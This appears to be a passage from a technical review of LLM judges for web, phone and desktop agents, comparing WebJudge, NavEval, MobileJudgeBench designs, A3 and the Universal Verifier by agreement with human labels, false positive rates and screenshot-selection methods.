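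The researchers identify such answers as a main reason WebVoyager's judge passed many failed runs on their benchmark. OSU NLP Group, the Ohio State laboratory that runs the Online-Mind2Web leaderboard, excludes final answers for the same reason and accepts only factual actions in the log, not the agent's commentary.

WebJudge doesn't read the agent's answer, which matters when the user wants information and not just the right page. In *WebRetriever*, Dong, Fu and colleagues (2026) gave agents 100 tasks that required finding a page and then reporting facts from it. Human reviewers found that an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the right page in 43 tasks but also reported the right information in only 21. For an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the numbers were 34 and 16. WebJudge can't tell these outcomes apart, so it is better suited to measuring navigation than to measuring whether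 the user got a correct reply.

### WebJudge against earlier judges

People labelled all the runs of the six agents on Online-Mind2Web. At least two annotators reviewed each run, and a third resolved disagreements. *An Illusion of Progress?* gives each judge's average agreement with those labels, in percent, on two backbones:

| Judge | Evidence besides the task | GPT-4o | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
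| AgentTrek | Screenshots, action log, agent's reasoning | 66.9 | – |
| WebVoyager | All screenshots, final answer | 73.9 | 78.7 |
| Pan and colleagues | Last screenshot, action log, final answer | 79.4 | 79.5 |
| WebJudge | Selected screenshots, action log | 83.6 | 85.7 |
| WebJudge-7B | Same, but the small model selects | – | 87.0 |

The judge from AgentTrek, a system that produces training data for web agents, could grade only the three agents that disclose their reasoning. WebVoyager's judge could not grade SeeAct, which gives no answer. On the five agents that WebJudge and WebVoyager's judge both graded, WebJudge with o4-mini still averages 85.7%, so it keeps its seven-point lead.

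Overall, sending the judge every screenshot was no better than sending the last one with a log. WebVoyager's judge trailed Pan and colleagues' judge by less than a point with o4-mini and by more with GPT-4o. But with o4-mini it was ahead by five or six points on the two strongest agents, Claude 3.7 and Operator. Both agents succeeded more than half the time, and Operator often produced more than a hundred screenshots. On Operator's runs, agreement fell markedly with length for both older judges, while WebJudge's stayed fairly high up to 80 steps. Outcome also varied with length, since Operator's failed runs were nearly twice as long as its successful ones.

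WebJudge's lead can't be credited entirely to screenshot selection, because WebJudge also adds the action log, drops the answer, lists the requirements and applies explicit rules about filters, and the researchers did not test these changes separately. The annotators worked from the same evidence that WebJudge receives, namely the task, the actions and the screenshots, which gives it an advantage over a judge that must also weigh the answer.

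The last two rows for o4-mini give the cleanest evidence about selection because they differ only in the model that scores the screenshots. Agreement rose by 1.3 points between them, and from 84.1% to 86.0% on the three agents whose runs the researchers kept out of the small model's training data. So the choice of screenshots affects the verdict, though this change had only a small effect.

Average agreement also hides what kind of errors a judge makes. From the human success rate, the judge's success rate and the agreement, one can work out approximate error rates for Operator's runs:

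| Version of WebJudge | Agreement | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.8% | 37% | 6% |
| o4-mini | 83.7% | 17% | 16% |
| WebJudge-7B with o4-mini | 86.3% | 15% | 13% |

Agreement differs by two points between the GPT-4o and o4-mini versions of WebJudge, but the GPT-4o version passes more than twice the share of failed runs. The second difference matters much more when WebJudge is used as a training reward.

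WebJudge was even stricter on AgentRewardBench. With o4-mini, it recognized only 47.8% of the successful runs, and only 17.3% on the WorkArena++ tasks. With GPT-4o, it recognized 71.2%, about as many as Pan and colleagues' judge on the same backbone, and its precision was six points higher, which suggests that the selected screenshots and key points helped. Lù and colleagues' simplified judge, which saw the last accessibility tree, recognized more successes than WebJudge did with GPT-4o, but at lower precision. For these tests, the Ohio State researchers also added the agent's reasoning to the action log, so WebJudge now saw the agent's own account of its work.

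### How selection loses evidence

WebJudge's second step scores each screenshot separately. Given the task $T$ and the list of key points $K$, screenshot $s_i$ gets the score $r_i = f(s_i, T, K)$, and the judge receives the set $\{s_i : r_i \ge 3\}$. Because each score depends on only one screenshot, it cannot reflect a contradiction between two.

Suppose the task is to find used cars from model years 2004 to 2012. The agent sets the filter correctly at step 8, but at step 14 it follows a link that reloads the list without the filter. Screenshot 8 shows a requirement being met and scores 5. Screenshot 14 shows an ordinary list of cars with no date filter in view, and may well score 2. The judge then receives evidence that the agent set the filter, but not that the filter later disappeared. With both screenshots, the judge could have compared them, though it might still have missed the difference.

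The scoring prompt makes this more likely because its criterion is whether an image shows essential steps or evidence for completing the task. A screenshot that confirms a requirement fits that criterion better than one in which something is missing, and no rule keeps the final screenshot if it scores low.

A mistake in the first step does similar damage. If the model leaves a requirement off the list, the screenshots relevant to it may score lower. Dong and colleagues also argue that errors in listing the requirements and matching screenshots to them limit the accuracy of the final verdict.

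The judge can't recover the lost information, because it gives its verdict in one request and can't retrieve discarded screenshots. The action log helps when it names what the agent clicked, as it does for SeeAct and Browser Use, but it helps less for Claude's computer-use agents, whose logs give click coordinates.

The risk of dropping a needed screenshot grows with the number of requirements. If a task has five requirements, each visible in a different screenshot, and the scorer keeps each of those screenshots with 90% probability, it keeps all five only 0.9⁵ = 59% of the time, assuming independent errors. The risk is often lower in real runs, because a filter usually stays visible on several screens and any one of them is enough. But if the scorer drops the only screenshot that shows whether a requirement was met, the judge cannot find evidence that it might have noticed in the full set.

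Rosset and colleagues have since retested both judges and built one that scores each screenshot against every requirement separately.

### Screenshots against network requests

Dong and colleagues tested the older judges again in July 2026, on new tasks and with a stronger backbone, and all of them graded the same runs by five agents. Average agreement with people, in percent, was as follows:

| Screenshots the judge receives | GPT-4o | o4-mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
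|---|---|---|---|
| Last one (Pan and colleagues) | 66.9 | 70.3 | 75.9 |
| All (WebVoyager) | 65.2 | 70.8 | 77.1 |
| Selected (WebJudge) | 71.2 | 75.1 | 81.0 |

The last two rows are in the same order as on Online-Mind2Web, but the gap between them shrinks as the backbone improves, from 6.0 points to 4.3 and then 3.9. Using all the screenshots also goes from slightly worse than using only the last one to slightly better. This would be expected if stronger models overlook less, but three backbones and differences of a point or two are weak evidence of a trend.

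All these agreement rates are low for these tasks. Agents rarely succeeded, so a judge that always answered "failure" would have agreed with people about 78% of the time on the set where agents worked unaided and 70% on the set where they received operating instructions. Even WebJudge on Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not do much better than that.

NavEval, the judge that Dong and colleagues propose, reached 91.2% agreement. It uses only the final screenshot, along with the action log, the addresses of visited pages and the network requests the browser sent during the run. When an agent filters a list of flights by price, for example, the request to the server may contain the exact price limit, even if the page doesn't display it clearly. A set of rules first discards requests to unrelated addresses and strips out random fields. Without these rules, agreement was still 87.8%, so most of the gain came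 from the requests themselves.

NavEval's advantage over WebJudge does not depend on a strong backbone. Dong and colleagues varied NavEval's backbone on three agents. With GPT-4o, NavEval agreed with people 86.4% of the time on those agents, while WebJudge averaged 71.7% with GPT-4o and 81.2% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. So a weaker model with the network requests did better than a stronger model with selected screenshots. The two judges also use different prompts, but wording alone cannot explain a gap of almost 15 points on the same backbone.

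Dong and colleagues also report 97.0% for NavEval on Online-Mind2Web, compared with at most 87.2% for WebJudge on the same three agents. This comparison is weaker because the WebJudge figures are taken from results published in 2025 with older backbones.

Evaluators can collect network requests only when they control the browser. The Ohio State researchers had to run Operator in OpenAI's remote browser and could collect only its screenshots and action descriptions, so NavEval, as designed, could not have judged those runs. Desktop programs that work on local files may send no network requests.

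## How many screenshots a phone judge needs: MobileJudgeBench

The comparisons on live websites changed the screenshots, the log and the prompt together, so they don't show how much the screenshots matter by themselves. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Ziqiang Wan, Li Gu and colleagues, August 2026) comes closer to showing this. It introduces MobileJudgeBench, a collection of 931 Android trajectories with human labels, and tests six judge designs on it with five backbones each. It then varies the number, size and choice of frames given to one of those designs.

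### The runs and their labels

The 289 tasks come from six benchmarks for phone agents: SPA-Bench, AndroidWorld, A3, AndroidArena, B-MoCA and AndroidLab. Four agents attempted them. Overall, 53% of the attempts were labeled successful, ranging from 36% for an agent using a Qwen model to 78% for one using GPT-5-mini. A judge that always answers "failure" would score only 47%, so plain accuracy is a usable measure here.

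Nine graduate students labelled the runs, with two to four per run. They could watch a video of each run and step through it, seeing the agent's reasoning and the screen before and after each action. They settled disagreements by discussion.

The best judge matched the final labels 90.9% of the time, while a single annotator was right an estimated 94% of the time. If two annotators make independent errors at the same rate *e*, they agree with probability 1 − 2*e*(1 − *e*), so the annotators' 88.4% agreement before discussion implies an *e* of about 6%. The labels they agreed on after discussion should be more accurate than a single annotator's.

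The annotators worked from recordings and could not inspect the phone. AndroidWorld's checking scripts, which do inspect it, matched the annotators' labels on 94.6% of that benchmark's 205 runs. On the remaining 11 or so, either the script or the annotators could be wrong.

### Six designs on five backbones

The MobileJudgeBench researchers adapted five judge designs from published benchmarks and wrote the sixth themselves as a simple baseline. The table gives each judge's accuracy in percent:

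| Judge | Evidence about the run | GPT-5-mini | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | GLM-4.6V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple baseline | Up to 48 evenly spaced frames, actions | 90.8 | 90.9 | 86.0 | 85.7 | 84.9 |
| SPA-Bench | Screenshots from the whole run | 90.6 | 89.8 | 84.7 | 80.1 | 82.2 |
| AgentRewardBench | Final state and the agent's log | 82.8 | 89.3 | 87.2 | 84.9 | 86.1 |
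| AndroidArena | Mostly text: accessibility trees and actions | 88.2 | 87.7 | 79.0 | 84.6 | 83.9 |
| A3, sliding window | Groups of frames and trees, in turn | 78.1 | 83.7 | 81.3 | 80.0 | 81.9 |
| A3, final state | Last frame and its tree | 76.4 | 83.8 | 78.4 | 81.5 | 78.1 |

The baseline always includes the first and last frames of the run. It beat the final-state judge on every backbone, by 4 to 14 points, but it did not always beat the other designs. The judge from AgentRewardBench, which relies on the log for everything before the final state, did slightly better than the baseline with Claude and GLM but eight points worse with GPT-5-mini.

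Across all 30 combinations of design and backbone, design explained more of the variation in accuracy than backbone did, mostly because of the two weak A3 modes. Without them, design explained 11% of the variation and backbone 49%. The rest came from how well particular designs suited particular backbones. SPA-Bench's judge, for example, was nearly the best with GPT-5-mini but the second worst with Qwen.

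Any two of these designs differ in more than the evidence they give the judge. The baseline's prompt also contains rules that favour accepting a run: the agent may complete the task midway through, later actions don't cancel the success unless they undo it, and a corrected mistake still counts as success. A judge that sees only the last screen could hardly apply the first two.

### What the last screen leaves out

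The A3 benchmark has its own judge, which can run in several modes. In the final-state mode, according to *A3* (Chai, Li and colleagues, 2025), the judge gets the task, the last screenshot and the accessibility tree for that screen. The prompt includes an instruction to check attributes in the tree such as "selected" and "activated", which a small picture may not show clearly. The simplified prompt published in the paper includes neither the actions nor the agent's answer.

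With GPT-5-mini, the final-state judge had a precision of 90.5% and a recall of 61.9%. About one in ten of the runs it passed had actually failed, and it missed nearly four in ten successful runs. The baseline, also using GPT-5-mini, had a slightly lower precision of 88.3% but a recall of 95.1%. It recognized about 164 more successful runs than the final-state judge and passed about 30 more failed ones.

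All but one of the other backbones follow the same pattern. The false positive rates below are calculated from the paper's figures for recall and balanced accuracy, because the paper does not report them.

| Backbone | Recall, last frame and tree | Recall, up to 48 frames | False positive rate, last frame and tree | False positive rate, up to 48 frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 61.9% | 95.1% | 7% | 14% |
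| Gemini 3 Flash | 84.7% | 96.3% | 17% | 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68.7% | 86.0% | 11% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 82.9% | 92.5% | 20% | 22% |
| GLM-4.6V | 70.5% | 93.3% | 13% | 24% |

Recall rose on every backbone, while the false positive rate fell only with Gemini. WebVoyager's judge changed in the same way when it received the whole run. Without the earlier frames, a judge apparently tends to answer "failure" when it can't confirm the result, so it marks some successful runs as failures.

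That clearly matters for a benchmark, though it may not for other uses. MobileJudgeBench compared the success rates that judges and people gave to 24 pairings of agent and benchmark. The final-state judge on GPT-5-mini was off by an average of 14.2 percentage points, and its ranking of the pairings correlated with the human ranking at 0.77. The baseline on the same backbone was off by 5.4 points, with a correlation of 0.96. Across the 30 judges, balanced accuracy predicted how well a judge would rank the agents, but precision did not predict it at all.

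False positives matter more in training. When the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter phone agent on AndroidWorld tasks, its best success rate on the full benchmark was 36.8% with the checking scripts as the reward. With the baseline judge as the reward, the best rate was between 26.4% and 30.2%, depending on which of three backbones the judge used.

### A window that moves through the run

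More frames don't help every design. Of the two A3 modes in the study, the one that covers the whole run averages only 1.4 points more than the final-state mode. The whole-run mode did better with GLM (by 3.8 points), Claude (2.9) and GPT-5-mini (1.7), about the same with Gemini, and 1.5 points worse with Qwen.

Chai and colleagues developed this mode because their first method of showing the whole run failed on longer tasks. They had merged all the screenshots into a single image and supplied the accessibility trees as text. This worked for runs of fewer than six screens, but with longer runs the image became "overly compressed and flat", and the judge's output was confused and included hallucinations.

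The replacement first splits the task into "essential states". For a flight search, these might include having the Booking.com app open, the one-way option selected, the right departure city, arrival city and date, the number of adults set to two, and results on the screen. A person or a model can write the list. The judge then moves through the whole run, looking at a few consecutive screens at a time, again merged into one image, and notes which states the agent has reached. The run passes if the judge finds that the agent reached every state.

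A checklist like this can easily reject successful runs. The flight search has seven states. If the judge recognizes each with 95% probability and its errors are independent, it passes only 0.95⁷ ≈ 70% of successful runs. With GPT-5-mini, the measured recall was 63.8%, barely above the final-state mode's 61.9%, while precision was 92.3%, the highest of all 30 judges. These results fit a judge that is too strict, although the small merged images could also explain them.

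The window can also let a failed run pass, because the judge never unticks a state. For example, an agent that sets the right date and later resets it can still pass.

A3's own evaluation of its judges was more favourable. On 50 tasks, single models agreed with people 80% to 86% of the time, and Chai and colleagues estimated that voting among several models would raise this above 92%. They later compared the judges' verdicts on six agents with human verdicts and found 93% to 95.5% agreement. But the judges passed only 3.9% to 21.9% of those agents' runs, so a judge that always answered "failure" would have scored about as well on the weakest agents. On MobileJudgeBench's balanced set, the same two modes scored 76.4% to 83.8%.

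### Text instead of pictures

The AndroidArena judge receives the run mostly as text. *Understanding the Weakness of Large Language Model Agents* (Xing, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the original version, in which GPT-4 judged from the history of actions and observations whether the agent had succeeded.

They found that the success rates the judge gave agents correlated at 0.87 and 0.91 with two scores that compare an agent's actions with a sequence recorded by a person. They did not check the judge's verdicts against human ones. The correlations show that the judge gives better agents higher success rates, but a judge that passed too many runs of every agent could produce similar ones.

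In MobileJudgeBench, the text judge scored 88.2% with GPT-5-mini and 87.7% with Gemini, each about three points below the baseline. With Claude it scored 79.0%, because it correctly identified only 66.9% of the successes.

The final-state judge is the weakest design in the study even though it also receives an accessibility tree, so the tree of the last screen does not make up for the missing steps. Text covering the whole run often does nearly as well as images. This suggests that covering the whole run matters more than whether the evidence is images or text, though the prompts also differ.

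The baseline's prompt can include trees and the agent's reasoning, but the MobileJudgeBench researchers left both out when they used the baseline as a reward. That configuration reached 92.2% accuracy with GPT-5-mini on the AndroidWorld part of the benchmark. So a judge can do well on short phone tasks from small screenshots and a list of actions, without the agent's reasoning.

### More frames or sharper frames

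A developer with a fixed budget can send a few large frames or many small ones. MobileJudgeBench compares three such settings for the baseline on GPT-5-mini, shrinking the frames to 1/4, 1/16 or 1/64 of their original size.

A fraction like this could refer to the length of a side or to the number of pixels, and the difference is large. The environment in which the agents ran is built on AndroidWorld, whose screenshots measure 2400 × 1080 pixels according to Rawles, Clinckemaillie and colleagues (2024), in *AndroidWorld*. The baseline's usual setting is 48 frames whose long edge is at most 600 pixels. That is a quarter of the original length and a sixteenth of the pixels, so the fractions refer to pixels. The cost of each setting in full-size frames is then the number of frames times the fraction:

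| Maximum frames | Share of pixels | Size of each frame | Maximum cost in full-size frames | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1/4 | 1200 × 540 | 4 | 91.2% |
| 48 | 1/16 | 600 × 270 | 3 | 90.6% |
| 192 | 1/64 | 300 × 135 | 3 | 86.6% |

If the fractions referred to side length, the three budgets would be 1, 0.19 and 0.05 full-size frames, so they would not be similar.

Sixteen sharper frames and 48 blurrier ones worked equally well. The gap between the first two rows is about six runs out of 931, too small to show a real difference. GPT-5-mini's answers vary when the same prompt is repeated, and the main comparison lists the 48-frame judge at 90.8%.

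The drop in the last row is real, but it must be due mostly to lower resolution rather than extra frames. Only 12 of the 931 trajectories have more than 48 frames. For all the others, raising the limit from 48 to 192 adds no frames and only cuts each frame to a quarter as many pixels. The judge lost about 37 verdicts, and extra frames can explain at most 12 of them. A line of text 40 pixels high on the original screen is 10 pixels high in the middle setting and 5 in the last one, where it is probably unreadable.

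The short runs also change how the settings compare on image input. The amounts in the table are upper limits that only long runs reach. A run with 20 frames uses the equivalent of 4 full-size frames in the first setting, 1.25 in the second and 0.31 in the third. So for a typical phone task, the 48-frame setting uses much less image input than the 16-frame one, at practically the same accuracy.

### Which eight frames

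Evenly spaced frames may miss brief events, such as a message that confirms a deletion and disappears after two seconds. The researchers therefore built a second sampler that prioritizes frames tied to informative actions: typing text, switching apps, navigating, ending the run, or changing to a different kind of action.

With a limit of 48 frames, the two samplers can differ only on the 12 longest runs. The judge was correct on 11 of these with event-based sampling and on 10 with uniform sampling. To compare the samplers on more runs, the researchers cut the limit to eight frames, so the samplers had to drop frames from 61.9% of the runs. Accuracy was 89.6% with uniform sampling and 89.3% with event-based sampling. The judge's verdict depended on the sampler in 57 runs, and the verdict with uniform sampling was correct in 30 of them.

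The 89.6% is more surprising, because it is only about one point below the result with 48 frames even though the judge was missing part of the evidence on more than 570 runs. One likely reason is that phone apps, like websites, often keep a choice visible for several screens. Another is that the prompt also includes the agent's actions.

These results apply to short runs. The baseline with "up to 48 frames" was given the entire run in 919 of 931 cases, so its success shows that a complete set of small frames works well but provides almost no evidence about sampling 48 frames from a long recording. In a run of 300 screens, 48 evenly spaced frames would miss a detail that appears on only one screen about five times out of six. The other 12 cases are too few to show how often such a loss would change the verdict.

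### Errors that persist across designs

To find out why judges fail, MobileJudgeBench examines the runs that at least four of the five adapted designs, not counting the baseline, got wrong on the same backbone. GPT-5-mini had 48 such persistent errors, of which 30 were successes it rejected. Qwen2.5-VL had 78, of which 71 were failures it accepted. Only 22 runs were on both lists, so the backbone largely determined the kind of error.

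They sorted the errors into seven categories. Two raters who independently classified a sample of 30 agreed on 29.

| Category | What goes wrong | GPT-5-mini | Qwen2.5-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last-frame anchoring | Judge relies on the last screen and misses earlier success | 12 | 1 |
| Unfamiliar success state | Judge demands more than the task does | 9 | 4 |
| Invisible state change | No screen shows the result | 7 | 1 |
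| Verification gap | One change lacks visible confirmation | 2 | 1 |
| Surface UI match | Screen merely looks like the goal | 8 | 17 |
| Partial completion | Part of the task is undone | 5 | 27 |
| Constraint violation | A condition such as "nearest" is ignored | 5 | 27 |

GPT-5-mini's largest group of errors was last-frame anchoring, or judging a task by its final screenshot. In one task, the agent had to create a subfolder named Agent_created inside the phone's DCIM folder. It did so, then navigated elsewhere. Because the final screenshot showed a different location, the judges concluded that the agent had failed.

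The final-state judge lacks the evidence it needs here. But three of the five designs cover the whole run, and since at least four failed, at least two of those three must have failed too. They had the earlier steps and gave them too little weight. The researchers suggest more screenshots, which should help a judge that lacks the decisive frame. A judge that already has it may benefit more from an explicit rule about success in the middle of a run, like the one in the baseline's prompt.

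Invisible state changes are harder to fix. In one task, an agent had to add several songs to the playing queue of a music app. It did this through a menu that opened and closed for each song, but it never opened the queue, so no screenshot shows which songs were in it. Even with every frame at full resolution, the judge would have to infer the result from the menu clicks. For the seven errors of this kind and the two verification gaps, the judge needed other evidence, such as the app's own data.

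The nine errors in the "unfamiliar" category have little to do with the evidence the judges were shown. The task "Start chatting in message" counts as done once the agent opens a new conversation, but the judges required a sent message. A clearer success criterion would resolve this.

Judges on both backbones made surface UI match errors, passing a run because the page looked right. In one task, the user asked for the cheapest one-way flight from Hong Kong to London on 31 August. The agent reached a results page with the right cities and date but never identified the cheapest flight. The evidence was visible in the screenshots, but the judges did not check whether the agent had met that part of the request.

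This list understates how many successful runs a final-state judge misses. An error counts as persistent only if nearly all the designs make it, so the list omits successes that only the final-state judge missed. With GPT-5-mini, that judge rejected about 188 successful runs, of which at most 30 are on the list. At least two other GPT-5-mini designs, with different inputs or prompts, correctly accepted each of the remaining 158 or more.

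In most of Qwen's persistent errors, by contrast, the judges credited the agent with the whole task after confirming only part of it. In one run, the agent had to find the nearest parking lot. It opened one of the results in Google Maps, and no judge checked whether that lot was the closest. In another, the agent had to create a note with a given name and text. The judges saw both in the editor and passed the run, but the agent had never saved the note, so the file did not exist.

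## Choosing screenshots for each requirement: the Universal Verifier

On phone tasks, many of the persistent errors came from judges that had the decisive screenshot but did not check it against one part of the request, such as "nearest" or "cheapest". In April 2026, Rosset and colleagues published the Universal Verifier, a judge for web agents. It turns the task into a list of criteria, picks screenshots for each criterion, and scores the criteria before giving a verdict on the whole run. Along with the screenshots, it receives the action log and the agent's final answer.

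### A rubric written from the task alone

In the first step, a model reads only the task and writes a rubric, a list of criteria that are each worth some points. In an early version, the model wrote and scored the rubric in a single request. It tended to write lenient criteria that it could already see the agent had met, so Rosset and colleagues split the request in two.

A rubric can also be too demanding. In one task, the agent had to find a live music event in Nashville on Eventbrite and then songs by any of the performers on Spotify. An early rubric gave points for ticket information, a link to the event and links to Spotify, although the user had requested none of these. The run earned 5 of 9 points and failed. With the same screenshots and a rubric without those criteria, it earned 5 of 6 and passed.

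The criteria must also be independent, so that an agent doesn't lose points more than once for the same mistake. One agent had to find who had the longest last name among the members of two boy bands and report that person's net worth. It chose Timberlake instead of Kirkpatrick and lost points for the choice, but not for reporting Timberlake's net worth. Some criteria are conditional. If the user wants organic blueberries, or ordinary ones if the shop has no organic ones, only the criterion that fits the shop's stock counts.

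The agent's process score is the share of applicable points it earns. The judge gives a separate yes-or-no verdict on the outcome, based on whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. An agent that runs into a CAPTCHA and reports it can get a perfect process score and still fail on outcome. The figures below are for outcome verdicts.

### A score for every frame and criterion

Next, a model scores each frame's relevance to each criterion, producing a matrix with one row per frame and one column per criterion. For each criterion, the judge keeps the *k* highest-scoring frames. In the example that Rosset and colleagues publish, the scores run from 0 to 10, and the high ones form a staircase because the agent worked through the criteria roughly in order.

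WebJudge gives each frame a single score for the whole task. An invented example shows the difference. The task is to find the newest full-time nursing job within 10 miles of Leeds, and the posting the agent opens mentions neither the hours nor the distance.

| Frame | Full-time | Within 10 miles | Newest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Job type set to "full-time" | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 2. Distance set to 10 miles | 2 | 7 | 0 |
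| 3. Results sorted by date | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| 4. Top posting, dated today | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 5. Same posting, scrolled down | 0 | 1 | 9 |

Suppose the judge can keep three frames. If it ranks all the frames by their best score on any criterion, it keeps frames 3, 4 and 5, which all concern the date, and has no evidence about the hours or the distance. If it takes the best frame for each criterion, it keeps frames 1, 2 and 3, which cover every requirement. WebJudge might keep all five frames, because it selects them by a score threshold rather than keeping a fixed number. It would lose frames 1 and 2 if its scorer rated them below the threshold or if a long run exceeded its frame cap.

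Two rules favour later frames. Once a criterion has a frame scoring above 7, the judge can ignore earlier frames scoring below 5 on it. When frames tie, the judge ranks the later one higher. With *k* = 2, the judge keeps frames 1 and 3 for the "full-time" criterion, since frames 2 and 3 tie for second place. If sorting the results had cleared the job-type filter, frame 3 would show that.

This protection is limited because the model, like WebJudge's, still scores one frame at a time. If the filter disappeared on a screen that scored low, the judge might never receive that screen.

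The matrix takes little more computation than WebJudge's single scores, because one request can cover a frame and all the criteria. A small model can handle these requests, and they can run in parallel. For a typical run with 47 frames and three criteria, Rosset and colleagues count 65 model requests, including 47 for the matrix. WebJudge would need 49 requests for the same run.

### Scoring with and without the screenshots

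After selecting the frames, the judge extracts the evidence relevant to each criterion from them. It scores the rubric twice, first using only the agent's text and actions, then adding the evidence from the screenshots, which overrides the agent's claims.

One pass omits the screenshots because Rosset and colleagues found that a model that can see them may use them to support a claim the agent had no basis for. A criterion that scores differently in the two passes may depend on such a claim, so the judge examines it more closely.

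In one run, the agent had to report notable performance figures for an image-captioning model. It answered that the model improved CIDEr, the standard caption-quality score, by 6.2%. The abstract of the research paper, which the agent had opened, gives 2.8%. The claim looks plausible in the text alone, and only the screenshot contradicts it.

The Universal Verifier also rejects claims that no screenshot supports, whereas WebVoyager's prompt told its judge to accept them. It marks a run as failed if the agent stopped looking too early, as when an agent asked to name the top team in the NHL's Western Conference checked only one of the conference's two divisions.

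*WindowsWorld* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that span several Windows programs, traces some of its judge's false positives to actions that looked successful in the history while another window covered the real result. Some false negatives occurred because the agent reached the goal and then minimized the window. Choosing frames for each criterion should help with these false negatives, but it can't reveal a result that stayed covered throughout.

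The judge then makes a separate pass for side effects, which a rubric written in advance can't list. For example, one user wanted to compare shipping options for a car part at two shops, and the agent put the part in the shopping cart. After this pass, the judge decides on the outcome and writes a report of the agent's errors.

### Why judges approve failed runs

These precautions respond to what Andrade, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *Let's Think in Two Steps*, call agreement bias, a judge's tendency to approve flawed behaviour. They collected about 1,300 agent runs, and the agents succeeded 47% of the time on VisualWebArena and 22% on OSWorld. The judges saw every screenshot and action but not the agent's reasoning. The reference labels came from checking scripts, after the researchers had repaired the faulty scripts in VisualWebArena.

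Their remedy, self-grounded verification, uses two requests. In the first, the model gets only the task and the opening screenshot, and describes how people usually do such a task. In the second, it judges the run with that description included in the request.

| Judge's backbone | False positive rate, ordinary judge | False positive rate, two requests | Recall, ordinary judge | Recall, two requests |
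|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45% | 24% | 94% | 88% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 60% | 35% | 96% | 92% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36% | 22% | 90% | 87% |
| GPT-5 | 22% | 13% | 86% | 85% |

The judges had all the screenshots in both conditions, so the errors that disappeared came from overlooking evidence they already had. Even GPT-5 marked more than a fifth of the failed runs as successful before it was given a description to compare them with.

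Trust in the agent's own account can't be the whole explanation, because the judges never read its reasoning, though they did see any answer it gave in its last action. In one VisualWebArena run, the agent had to find the location of an item whose picture included a Black Friday logo. It answered "Shaw (Washington, D.C.)" without opening a single page. The judge approved and wrote that the location appeared on the product page, though no screenshot showed that page. The answer happened to be right, so the script passed the run too.

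With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge on VisualWebArena, taking a majority vote over eight answers lowered the false positive rate only from 53% to 52%. On failed runs, a single sampled answer was correct just 48% of the time, so the majority was often wrong too. Access to web search made the judge slightly more lenient.

Writing the description in a separate request made a large difference. When the same model wrote the description and the verdict in one request, it still passed 51% of the failed runs. Splitting the request while keeping the prompts almost the same lowered this to 33%, and a special prompt for the description lowered it to 29%. Andrade and colleagues found that a model that can see the run tends to write a description that fits the run, much as the early rubrics did.

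The two-request judge recognizes fewer successes with almost every backbone, partly because the scripts are lenient. For example, when the task was to buy the least expensive canvas print with grapes, the script passed an agent that bought the first search result. The stricter judge failed the agent for not comparing prices.

Andrade and colleagues also found that judges did better on longer runs. On OSWorld, the ordinary judges wrongly passed 59% of the failed runs of up to ten steps but only 11% of those longer than thirty. Long runs were easy to judge, though, because only 2% succeeded and the agent had often wandered into irrelevant programs. *OSReward* found the opposite for desktop tasks, where false positives were concentrated on long runs. The agents may explain the difference, since a capable agent's failure is harder to detect after fifty sensible steps.

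### Tests against human labels

To test the Universal Verifier, Rosset and colleagues built CUAVerifierBench from runs by Fara-7B, a small Microsoft web agent. In-house experts labelled 140 runs on WebTailBench, a benchmark of web tasks. Annotators hired through Browserbase, a company that sells tools for building browser agents, labelled 106 runs on Online-Mind2Web. The next table compares the judges' verdicts with these labels. FPR is the false positive rate and FNR is the false negative rate.

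| Judge and backbone | Kappa, 140 runs | FPR | FNR | Kappa, 106 runs | FPR | FNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, GPT-4o | 0.31 | 45% | 24% | 0.13 | 60% | 12% |
| WebVoyager, GPT-5.2 | 0.43 | 10% | 44% | 0.36 | 28% | 18% |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 0.44 | 22% | 33% | 0.26 | 40% | 12% |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 0.33 | 7% | 57% | 0.31 | 26% | 29% |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 0.64 | 1% | 32% | 0.58 | 8% | 31% |

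The Universal Verifier has the highest kappa and the lowest false positive rate on both sets. Most of the drop in false positives that Rosset and colleagues emphasize comes from using a newer model. They report a fall to near zero from at least 45% for WebVoyager's judge and 22% for WebJudge, but those judges ran on older models. On GPT-5.2, the two judges' false positive rates on the 140 runs were 10% and 7%.

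The stronger backbone made the older judges stricter but not uniformly better. WebJudge on GPT-5.2 rejected 57% of the successful runs in the first set, and its kappa fell from 0.44 to 0.33. The Universal Verifier's advantage on that set is that it rejected far fewer successful runs while passing almost no failed ones.

The Universal Verifier's design also helps with weaker models. With GPT-4o, it reached a kappa of 0.53 on the 140 runs, compared with 0.31 for WebVoyager's judge on the same model. With o4-mini, it reached 0.59, compared with 0.44 for WebJudge. It still passed 36% of the failed runs with GPT-4o, so a near-zero false positive rate requires both the design and a strong model.

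The 140 runs are not an independent test, however, because the lead designer used them to refine the verifier through 32 experiments over three weeks. The rates in the table also imply that only 59 of the runs were failures. The 8% rate on the other set is a better guide to how often the judge will pass a failed run on new tasks.

Even an 8% false positive rate matters when most attempts fail. The published rates imply that people counted 17 of the 106 Online-Mind2Web runs as successes. The Universal Verifier passed about 12 of these and about 7 failures, a precision of roughly 62%. On the same backbone, precision was about 34% for WebJudge and 36% for WebVoyager's judge. This difference matters for training data. *Fara-1.5* (Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues) describes a pipeline in which verifiers judge an agent's demonstrations, and Browserbase offers the Universal Verifier as a source of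 training rewards in *building verifiers for computer use agents*.

For benchmark scores, missed successes are the larger problem. Rosset and colleagues ran the Universal Verifier on 599 Fara-7B runs from WebTailBench and found a success rate of 23.2%, against 39.6% from the benchmark's own judge. They treated their verdicts as correct and concluded that the benchmark's judge was too lenient. But if the Universal Verifier misses 32% of successes and passes 1% of failures on these runs too, the true rate is (0.232 − 0.01) / (0.68 − 0.01), or about 33%, which is closer to the benchmark's figure than to theirs.

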